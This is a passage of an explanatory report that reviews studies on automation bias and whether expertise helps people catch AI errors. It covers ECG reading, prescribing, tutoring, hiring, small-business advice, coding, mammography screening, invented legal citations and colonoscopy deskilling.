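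In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues compared 15 junior cardiology fellows with 15 fellows from other branches of internal medicine at a Czech hospital. All of them worked shifts in its emergency department, where they regularly read ECGs. Each fellow diagnosed the same 100 ECGs once without help and once with a single suggested diagnosis, which the researchers had made wrong for half of the ECGs. The rounds were four weeks apart, and half of the fellows did the round with suggestions first.

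| Fellows | Agreed with correct suggestions | Agreed with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 89.6% | 30.7% |
| Other specialties | 87.5% | 42.3% |

The cardiology fellows accepted fewer wrong suggestions without rejecting more correct ones, so they were not just less willing to take advice. But with only 15 fellows in each group, the roughly 12-point difference in accepting wrong suggestions could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

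How often doctors agreed with wrong suggestions also doesn't show how much those suggestions harmed their accuracy. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond et al., 2018) appears to analyse the same 9,000 readings, and reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. If these are proportional falls from unaided accuracy, the cardiology fellows would have lost as many percentage points as the others only if their unaided accuracy was about 1.4 times as high.

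The gap was probably smaller than that. Novotny and colleagues estimate that when a cardiology fellow had a 50% chance of a correct reading, a comparable fellow from another specialty had about a 43% chance. Starting from those figures, the cardiology fellows would lose about 22 percentage points and the others about 25. The estimate adjusts for the fellows' confidence, which was higher among the cardiology fellows, so the unadjusted gap may be wider and the two losses closer together. A matching specialty seems to have made these doctors harder to sway, but it may have done much less to limit their loss of accuracy.

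The cardiology fellows' confidence did not reliably indicate when they were right. They remained more confident than the others even on readings that the researchers judged dangerously wrong. Bond and colleagues also found that wrong suggestions weakened the link between confidence and accuracy in both groups. A doctor who uses confidence to decide when to overrule the computer would therefore have a less reliable guide when the computer is wrong.

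In a final round, each trace came with four suggested diagnoses, one of which was always correct. Both groups did better than they had without help, and Novotny and colleagues recommend that ECG machines offer several diagnoses instead of one. However, a real machine's list may not include the correct diagnosis.

The fellows also had no information about the patients, which removed one way for a good doctor to catch a mistake. Clinicians miss errors in real care too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of them, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

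### Doctors with more years of practice

The fellows in the Czech study were on average in their third year of postgraduate training, so the study provides almost no evidence about seniority. Goddard's doctoral study, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), tested 26 British general practitioners with 2 to 40 years of clinical experience. They chose prescriptions for 20 written cases. After each answer, they saw advice from a simulated decision-support system and could change their prescription. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases.

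The advice raised the doctors' accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%. They replaced a wrong prescription with a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one with a wrong one in 5.2%. The second figure looks small because it is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was right. The advice was wrong in 156 cases, and the doctors would have started out right on about 79 of them if their initial accuracy on those cases was also 50.4%. They switched from right to wrong about 27 times. If all these switches followed wrong advice, the doctors abandoned roughly a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong, much as the pathologists in the lung trial did.

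More experienced doctors changed their answers less often (a fairly strong correlation of −0.61). Experience was only weakly correlated with accuracy, positively before the advice (0.23) and negatively after it (−0.19), and both correlations could easily be due to chance. This is what one would expect if experienced doctors were less willing to take advice, good or bad, rather than better at spotting bad advice. When a system is right 70% of the time, reluctance to switch prevents more corrections than errors.

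Goddard also split the doctors into those with up to 12 years of experience and those with at least 15. The less experienced group made more switches from right to wrong, but Goddard reports that the difference was not significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. There were so few of these switches that the study could easily have missed a real protective effect of experience. The measure of experience was also crude, because it counted years of any clinical work rather than years of prescribing in general practice.

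Evidence from hospital records is similarly unclear. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, examined 159,630 ECG reports that physicians at a Los Angeles hospital had reviewed between 2011 and 2023. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of the computer's reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues suggest that more experienced physicians may scrutinize the reports more closely or be more confident in overruling the software.

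The figures only partly support that, since the most senior physicians changed far fewer reports than those in mid-career. Eight busy readers accounted for 80,000 of the reports, so the rate for a whole age group may reflect the habits of one or two people. The software also improved. Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, so those who did most of their reading early on would have had more to correct. Above all, Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change and did not check whether the physician or the computer was right.

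Research on seniority with current language models has mostly measured how much doctors benefit from using them, not how well doctors resist their mistakes. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 mid-career and senior orthopaedic doctors in China diagnosed 40 cases before and after getting a language model's help. The benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.10), but the researchers warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

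### Whether training in AI can replace medical knowledge

The planted errors in Qazi and colleagues' trial misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course, so 20 hours of training is not enough to remove the problem. The trial can't show whether the course reduced it, because all the participants had taken the course. The group's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians. They were all AI-trained too, so that trial can't show whether training helps either.

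To test whether AI training can substitute for domain expertise, researchers would need to vary both. They could give the same wrong suggestions to specialists and non-specialists, half of each group having taken the course, and compare their accuracy with that of similar doctors who answered unaided. If the course protected doctors as well as specialist knowledge does, trained non-specialists would lose no more accuracy than untrained specialists.

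A course teaching doctors that language models can sound confident when they are wrong may persuade them to check more often, but it may not help them identify the errors. A physician who knows that some of six suggestions may be wrong still has to work out which ones, and that takes knowledge of the diseases involved. Without it, a suspicious doctor can only reject good and bad advice alike or accept whatever looks reasonable.

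General suspicion of the system did not reliably protect doctors in Goddard's study. Four said afterwards that they had found it unreliable, yet each had changed between two and four answers after seeing its advice, and two had switched from a right answer to a wrong one at least once. Experience with such tools was no clear protection either. Doctors who more often used decision-support systems made about as many harmful switches as those who rarely or never used them, although few of the doctors used them much.

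Medical students are a useful test of whether training about AI helps people with little medical knowledge. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. They still had trouble telling the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence. This result is consistent with the view that doctors need medical knowledge to apply what they learn about AI, but the pilot did not compare the students with practising doctors.

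Training could also increase the harm if it mainly encourages people to use AI more. The consultants who received a prompting overview may have done worse on the brand case than those who had GPT-4 alone. Qazi and colleagues' course taught prompting and critical evaluation, which could have opposite effects on harm. Better prompting makes a model more useful, which gives a doctor more reason to consult it, including on the cases it gets wrong.

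## Experiments in other skilled work

Researchers documented experts' excessive trust in machines in aviation before they studied it in medicine. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional airline pilots fly simulated routes with automated systems that sometimes missed a problem or reported one that did not exist. The pilots overlooked problems the automation missed and acted on its false reports. Telling them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Since all the pilots were trained, the experiment shows that training does not eliminate automation bias, but it does not show how much worse novices would have done.

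More recent experiments in teaching, hiring and business have compared people at different levels of skill or experience.

### Tutors judging praise

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After a short training module, both groups read comments that tutors had written to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether each comment was effective praise. Effective praise is sincere and specific, and it credits the student's effort instead of talent, so "good job" is not enough. Two senior tutors had decided the correct answers, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

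Each participant judged 20 comments without AI and 20 in each of four conditions with AI. In one, they saw only GPT-4's label of the praise as effective or ineffective. In the others, they also saw its written reasons, highlighting on the relevant words, or both. GPT-4 made the errors itself, but the researchers chose the comments so that it was wrong on four in every 20.

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when GPT-4 was wrong ended up agreeing with it. Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance, although some of these people would have made the same mistake alone. Subtracting the error rate without AI gives the harm:

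| What participants saw | Tutors: wrong answers when GPT-4 was wrong | Online participants: same | Tutors: harm | Online participants: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | – | – |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 14.4 points | 21.9 points |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 13.8 points | 25.6 points |
| Label and reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 23.4 points | 26.1 points |
| Label, highlighting and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 20.2 points | 30.3 points |

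When shown only a label, the tutors abandoned at least 30% of the right answers they would have given alone, and the online participants at least 47%. This difference may not reflect protection from expertise, because the tutors were no better at the task. Without AI, they were right on 69.6% of all comments, compared with 71.4% for the online participants.

The tutors also rejected more correct labels. When they saw only a label, they accepted 79% of correct labels and 66% of wrong ones, a difference of 13 percentage points. The online participants accepted 87% and 76%, a difference of 11 points. Both groups were therefore about equally poor at telling correct labels from wrong ones. In the chest X-ray experiment, the same difference was 41 points for radiologists, who did know more about the images than the other physicians.

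GPT-4 was right on 80% of comments, and either group would have matched that by copying every label. With only a label, the tutors were right on 70.3% and the online participants on 74.2%, though this gap could be due to chance. The tutors' reluctance to follow GPT-4 therefore lost them more right answers than it saved. They may have resisted its labels because they felt qualified to judge praise, as Wolczynski and colleagues would expect.

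When GPT-4 gave written reasons without highlighting, the gap between the groups' error rates narrowed to 4.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Written reasons made participants more likely to follow GPT-4 whether it was right or wrong, which supports the worry that a written argument makes it harder for doctors to reject a wrong diagnosis. But the reasons may not have removed the tutors' advantage, because the gap was 12 points when participants saw both reasons and highlighting, and each gap has a margin of error of about ten points.

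The difference in harm is also uncertain because each person saw only four wrong labels in each condition. The groups differed in age as well as training, with the tutors averaging 22 years old and the online participants 39. Both groups typically spent only six or seven seconds on a comment when they saw just a label, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a tutor would treat advice about a student they knew.

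### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A person who could catch an AI's errors may still not look for them. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because it gives people less reason to check.

In a simplified version of his model, a recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or make the effort to check it, and checking always reveals the right answer. The recruiter checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong is high enough to justify the effort (say, above 20%). A recruiter whose AI is wrong 25% of the time then checks everything and makes no mistakes, while one whose AI is wrong 15% of the time accepts everything and is right on 85% of applications.

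To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job. They had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults who had taken a mathematics test, so he knew which candidates were good enough. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

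The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Those with AI knew how accurate their system was and practised with it before assessing the 32 applications that counted. The main analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, 19 with the 85% system and 30 with the 75% system. The worse system clearly slowed them down, but the evidence that it made them more accurate is weak. They were right on 75.4% of applications with the worse system and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The worse system's advantage was larger on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the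 adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have been right on 85% of applications if they had always followed the better system. He thinks they should have intervened less. He also notes that the better system was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected how much people checked.

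His first objection also points to a difference between the model and the experiment. In the model, a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters working without AI were right only 72.3% of the time, less often than even the worse AI system, so paying more attention could not be expected to fix most of that system's mistakes.

Dell’Acqua attributes the benefit of the worse AI to experienced recruiters. He counted recruiters as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience in the field, which left 113 in the experienced group and 49 in the other. Adding his estimated effects of each system to each group's accuracy without AI gives these approximate results:

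| Recruiters | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| More experienced | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |

Only the experienced recruiters did better with the worse system than with the better one, but the results don't establish that experience was the reason. The worse system raised their accuracy by just 2.7 points more than it raised the others', with a margin of error of about six points. It also slowed both groups by similar amounts, about 11 seconds for the experienced recruiters and nine for the others.

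The results with the perfect system are a little more suggestive. Every wrong answer there meant that a recruiter had rejected correct advice. Experienced recruiters did this on about 16% of applications and the others on 13%. This resembles the tutors' reluctance, but the difference could again be due to chance.

None of this shows who caught the AI's errors, because the paper does not report separate results for applications the AI got wrong. Those results can't be reliably worked out from its other figures either. The paper reports that recruiters followed the 75% system on about 53% of applications. Combined with their accuracy when using it, this would mean they rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe because they were right only 72% of the time without AI.

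### Business owners choosing among suggestions

Business advice can be sound for one shop and harmful for another, unlike labels and hiring recommendations, which are either right or wrong. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI business advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya. About half got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that answered questions with three to five practical suggestions. The others got a guide to running a business, which hardly any of them seem to have acted on.

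The researchers split the owners at the midpoint of their earlier revenue and profit, then compared owners with and without AI within each half, so regression to the mean cannot explain the results.

On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to entrepreneurs' performance. The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports that the adviser made the weaker half of entrepreneurs do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger half do over 15% better. The loss is better established, with a p-value of 0.02 against 0.09 for the gain after correcting for the number of tests.

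In the February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues suggested that the loss arose because weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. Their later analysis found no such difference. Weaker and stronger owners asked about similar topics, and a statistical model could not predict which group an owner belonged to from the text of their questions or of GPT-4's answers. The two groups also asked about equally often. Owners with the adviser received about 24 suggestions on average.

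Stronger and weaker owners acted on different advice. Otis and colleagues compared owners' descriptions of the changes they had made to their businesses. In the weaker half, 39% of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the AI adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the adviser described more unusual changes than those without it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

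So the weaker owners seem to have chosen badly among the suggestions rather than received worse ones. Even so, they could choose badly only because some of the advice was bad for their businesses. GPT-4 had little information about each business beyond what the owner typed, so owners had to use their own knowledge to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Discounts and advertising probably don't account for the whole loss. If the loss had come only from the extra 12% of weaker owners who mentioned them, those owners would have had to lose roughly 70% to 85% of their revenue and profit to lower the average by 8% to 10%. Some owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further on GPT-4's advice, and others may have made different mistakes. The owners' short descriptions of their changes cannot show which ones lost money.

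Past revenue and profit are also imprecise measures of business skill, because they depend on location, savings and luck too, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for only a year. An owner needs cash to buy gaming accessories to rent out, but not to lower prices. The stronger owners may therefore have had better options as well as better judgement.

Otis and colleagues report in their appendix that the adviser's effect on owners who used ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment did not differ significantly from its effect on the rest. They put the share of weekly users at 36%, which is hard to reconcile with the magazine article's statement that 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool. As in medicine, familiarity with AI seems to be a poor substitute for knowledge of the field, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

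### Programmers and faulty code

Computer code would be good material for testing whether expertise helps people catch errors, because researchers can plant a bug, give the same program to beginners and veterans, and count how many in each group find it. Several recent studies come close to this design.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned programmers to fix faulty programs with or without language models. One of their questions was whether the models helped experienced programmers more or less than novices, but they describe their sample as limited.

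Even a large sample would not have shown which group was more easily fooled by wrong suggestions, because participants submitted their corrections to a program prover, a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. A wrong suggestion could waste their time, but the prover would fail to verify it, so they did not have to spot the error by reading. Most programmers have no such check on their everyday work, since it requires a precise specification.

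In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that those with more years of programming experience reported reading AI-generated code more closely and being less likely to accept it on the basis of the AI's apparent confidence. Both relationships were weak, with rank correlations of 0.27 and −0.26. Only a quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running the code.

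All but one respondent had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more such bugs, with a much stronger correlation of 0.66. This fits the idea that careful reading prevents errors, but people can report only the bugs they eventually found, so a careless programmer who never discovers them would look better in the survey than they should.

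Observing programmers at work avoids that problem. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One immediately saw that the AI's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could alter the request and change someone else's profile. The code would work normally for an honest user, and seeing the danger takes some knowledge of how people attack websites, whereas a lawyer can detect a fabricated citation just by looking it up.

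The other participant asked the AI whether there were other security concerns, and its answer included a kind of attack the participant had not considered. The consultants who challenged GPT-4 usually got more arguments for its original answer. Asking an AI what it has left out may work better than asking it to defend its answer, but one coding session is very little evidence. The study is also far too small, with only two successes in 14 sessions, to show whether experience made the difference.

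*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) is much larger, with 2,636 recorded student sessions. Its researchers added small, realistic bugs to AI-generated code in a programming class, which let them compare how students dealt with the planted bugs and with the AI's own. But the participants were all students. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which both novices and experts struggled to detect errors in code from language models. One group may still be better at it than the other, but none of these studies measures what share of the same bugs junior and senior programmers catch.

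### People who outperform the AI

If expertise helps people work with AI, they might add the most where they already outperform it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

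The tutors and recruiters fit this pattern. The tutors were less accurate than GPT-4, and the recruiters were less accurate than the 85% system. In both cases, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone. The 75% system was only slightly better than the recruiters, and recruiters using it were about as accurate as the system alone.

The consultants do not fit the meta-analysis's average result, because they were better than GPT-4 at the brand case but did worse when they used it. An average allows for exceptions, and one case built to make an AI fail is hardly typical of the experiments in a meta-analysis. Still, their result shows that being better than the AI at a task is not enough to protect people from its mistakes.

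Experts can perform better with an AI than alone and still be misled by its errors. Suppose an expert working alone is right on 90 cases out of 100 and an AI is right on 80. On the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, the expert would have been right on 16 but abandons four of those answers. On the other 80, the expert would have been right on 74, and the AI corrects five of the remaining six. The expert now gets 91 cases right, one more than before, despite abandoning a quarter of the correct answers that conflicted with the AI's.

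## What happens in ordinary practice

Outside an experiment, a patient may go undiagnosed or a client may lose a case if an expert misses an AI's error. The AI also errs at its real rate, and colleagues may catch what one person misses. Working conditions can be harder too. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) warn that automation bias may be stronger when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff. Their paper, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, is a joint statement by radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

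In records of everyday work, an error that nobody notices goes unrecorded or is discovered only when the patient falls ill. The records rarely include an answer to the same case made without the AI, so researchers usually can't calculate the harm from wrong advice. Experts and beginners may also work on different cases. If a department gives its hardest scans to its most senior staff, they could miss more of the AI's errors than juniors do, even if they would catch more on the same scans.

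### Breast screening with AI in use

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either radiologist found something suspicious, a group that included both discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. For each examination, the radiologists could choose whether to read it in a program with AI.

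The AI tagged more than half of all examinations as normal in advance. It also showed an alarm when a radiologist had just judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this alarm 2,233 times. They changed their assessment in 1,077 cases (48%) and kept it in the other 1,156. The groups then called back 541 of the women whose alarms the radiologists had accepted, and 204 of them had breast cancer.

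About four in five of the accepted alarms therefore led to no cancer diagnosis, but radiologists dismissed half of the accepted alarms in group discussions before the women had further tests. A lone reader in an experiment has no colleagues to do this. It is still unclear how well the radiologists chose which alarms to reject, because some of the women whose alarms they rejected may have had cancers that nobody found at the time. Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for these cancers in two to three years of follow-up.

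The AI also tagged some cancers as normal. Radiologists using the AI program found 20 of these, so the tag did not always stop them from looking carefully. The AI produced tags for the other examinations too, which allows a rough comparison with radiologists who used their usual software:

| Examinations tagged normal | At least one radiologist used the AI program | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
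| Discussed by the group | 51.9 per 1,000 | 50.9 per 1,000 |
| Woman called back | 12.3 per 1,000 | 10.8 per 1,000 |
| Cancer found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

At the rate in the right-hand column, the radiologists with AI would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The tag may have led them to overlook some, as the experienced British readers missed cancers that their software had not marked. But they called back slightly more of these women, which doesn't suggest blind trust in the tag. The difference in cancers found could also be due to chance. Even if the tag caused 16 misses, the alarms led to 204 diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

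The comparison is also imperfect because radiologists could see the tags in their worklists before choosing a program. Some used the AI program to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more of the cancers among the examinations read without AI, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for it. They did not compare radiologists by experience.

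In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues describe a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI system independently read mammograms from 54,991 women. A group then discussed every examination that any of the three had flagged.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women called back | Share of those called back who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
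| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The groups were about three times as likely to act on a flag from only one radiologist as on one from only the AI, yet the women they called back because of the AI were far more likely to have cancer. The groups seem to have wanted stronger evidence before following the AI, which would be under-reliance. However, the same figures could arise if the AI had flagged a mixture of clear cancers and obvious false alarms, and the groups had applied the same standard to every flag. The best test is whether cancer was later found in any of the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and the groups did not call back. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports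 that the researchers will check this once enough time has passed.

The radiologists also found 18 cancers that the AI had not flagged, almost as many as the 19 that only the AI flagged. They read the mammograms without seeing the AI's verdict, so the absence of a flag could not discourage them from looking.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, show more fully what screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with two radiologists and no AI. Using AI therefore did not lead to more missed cancers overall, but this could be because the radiologists caught the cancers it missed or because it missed few.

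Radiologists and AI may also miss the same cancers. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, an October 2026 study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips, the AI marked the right spot for only 3 of 18 cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. If the radiologists would have missed the other 15 without AI, the AI did not turn any correct readings of them into wrong ones. Because radiologists missed all 18, these cases don't show how often radiologists find cancers that the AI misses.

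Radiologists seem to reject many of an AI's false alarms on chest X-rays. *Navigating the Spectrum* reports that an AI system in clinical use produced 1.7 times as many positive findings by itself as radiologists did when using it, so they must have rejected at least 41% of its findings. Skill may not be the only reason, because most such tools analyse only the frontal image, while the radiologists could also see the side view.

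### Invented citations in court

The screening studies include only trained radiologists, but court records cover both lawyers and people who represent themselves. AI systems sometimes invent cases or quotations, and some of these end up in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, has collected examples in a public database since 2023. According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the database held 1,600 examples from 35 countries by June 2026, most of them from the United States.

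Vaquill AI (2026), a software company, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026. Of these, 587 (39%) involved a lawyer and about 890 involved a person without one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported a similar split in June, about 40% to 60%. The labels seem fairly reliable. Stanford CIS (2025), a centre for internet law, examined 117 American entries filed under lawyers and other legal staff and found that only two involved people representing themselves.

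This does not show that lawyers are less likely to file invented citations, because the database does not record how many AI-assisted documents each group files. If lawyers file ten times as many as people representing themselves, their rate of recorded errors is about one-fifteenth as high. If they file half as many, their rate is about a third higher.

The database also omits errors that lawyers catch by checking before they file, such as an AI-supplied precedent that turns out not to exist. Courts and opponents may scrutinise the two groups' filings differently, which would change how many errors they find in each.

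The number of lawyers in the database has risen quickly. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court, citing the database, put the number of American cases involving lawyers at 239 in February 2026. That is well under half of Vaquill AI's October count, although the two may use different definitions. The rise could reflect wider use of AI or more thorough checking by courts, so it does not show that lawyers have become more careless.

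The cases show that legal training offers little protection to someone who doesn't check the AI's output. Anyone can expose an invented case by searching for it, so lawyers who file one aren't doing so for lack of legal knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that judges have made such mistakes too.

Other errors in the database, such as misrepresented legal rules, are harder to spot because recognizing them takes some legal knowledge. One entry, for a 2024 filing in Hawaii by a person without a lawyer, lists two misrepresented rules, two invented cases and two false quotations. If expertise protects lawyers, misrepresented rules should make up a smaller share of their recorded errors than of other people's, and invented cases a larger share. So comparing the two groups by type of error would be more informative than comparing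 their totals.

### Whether experts question the tool

Unlike a lawyer, who can look up a citation, a radiologist often can't see what an AI's conclusion is based on. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how radiologists dealt with this in three hospital departments. In two of them, radiologists stopped using the AI's output in their final judgements. In the third, they consistently used it and routinely worked out how its conclusions related to their own.

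All the radiologists were experts, so expertise alone did not determine whether they questioned the AI. Questioning an AI does not guarantee catching its errors either, since some consultants who challenged GPT-4 still accepted the wrong brand.

Experts can also find out that a system is poor before anyone relies on it. In an earlier field study by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), a hospital ran its own pilot studies of five AI tools with excellent reported accuracy, and all five did poorly. When managers looked into why, they realised that the accuracy figures were based on treating experts' recorded conclusions as correct, although those conclusions were often uncertain. They also realised that the tools had not captured how experts reach their conclusions. A radiologist who saw the output for one patient at a time would probably have taken much longer to notice such a problem.

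Experts who understand a system's limits don't always pass that understanding on. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) compared two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which it calls Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-based simulation that predicts how a policy will affect housing, jobs and traffic over 20 years. The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026).

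Ocean's planners showed the public detailed 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences came to treat the predictions as fact and saw little need for the planners' advice, an effect Leonardi and Leavell call "artificial certainty". Mountain's planners left out much of the detail, used ordinary charts and presented the simulation as secondary to their own judgement, and their audiences remained aware of the uncertainty.

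This false certainty arose mainly among the people the planners advised, although Leavell also says that Ocean treated a prediction as reality. The study did not test whether either group of planners was better at catching the simulation's errors, but it suggests that an expert's doubts protect other people only if the expert makes those doubts clear.

### Whether the skill wears away

People who rely on an AI may get less practice at doing the work themselves, and losing that skill would make them worse at catching its errors. The usual measure of harm could hide this loss. The invented expert was right on 90% of cases alone and abandoned 40% of those right answers after wrong advice, which left her right on 54% of the cases where the AI was wrong. If her unaided accuracy slips to 80% and she still abandons 40% of her right answers, she is right on only 48% of those cases. Yet the harm,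 measured from her new unaided accuracy, falls from 36 points to 32. A study that began after she had lost some skill could therefore make her look better protected than before.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years. In late 2021, the centres began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, with the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

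Budzyń and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain it. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

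The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* includes an objection from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London. He argues that the doctors may have been rushed or tired, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months. His point about workload is reasonable, but the doctors' total workload may have grown by less than this, because the figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies and leave out screening ones. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for diagnostic examinations of more patients from their waiting lists.

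That change could also have affected the results by bringing in different patients. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead favor the explanation that working with AI had made the doctors worse at detection without it. They suggest that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier trials.

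The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) add that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination rather than lost an ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses.

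Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that compared doctors by experience. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
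|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

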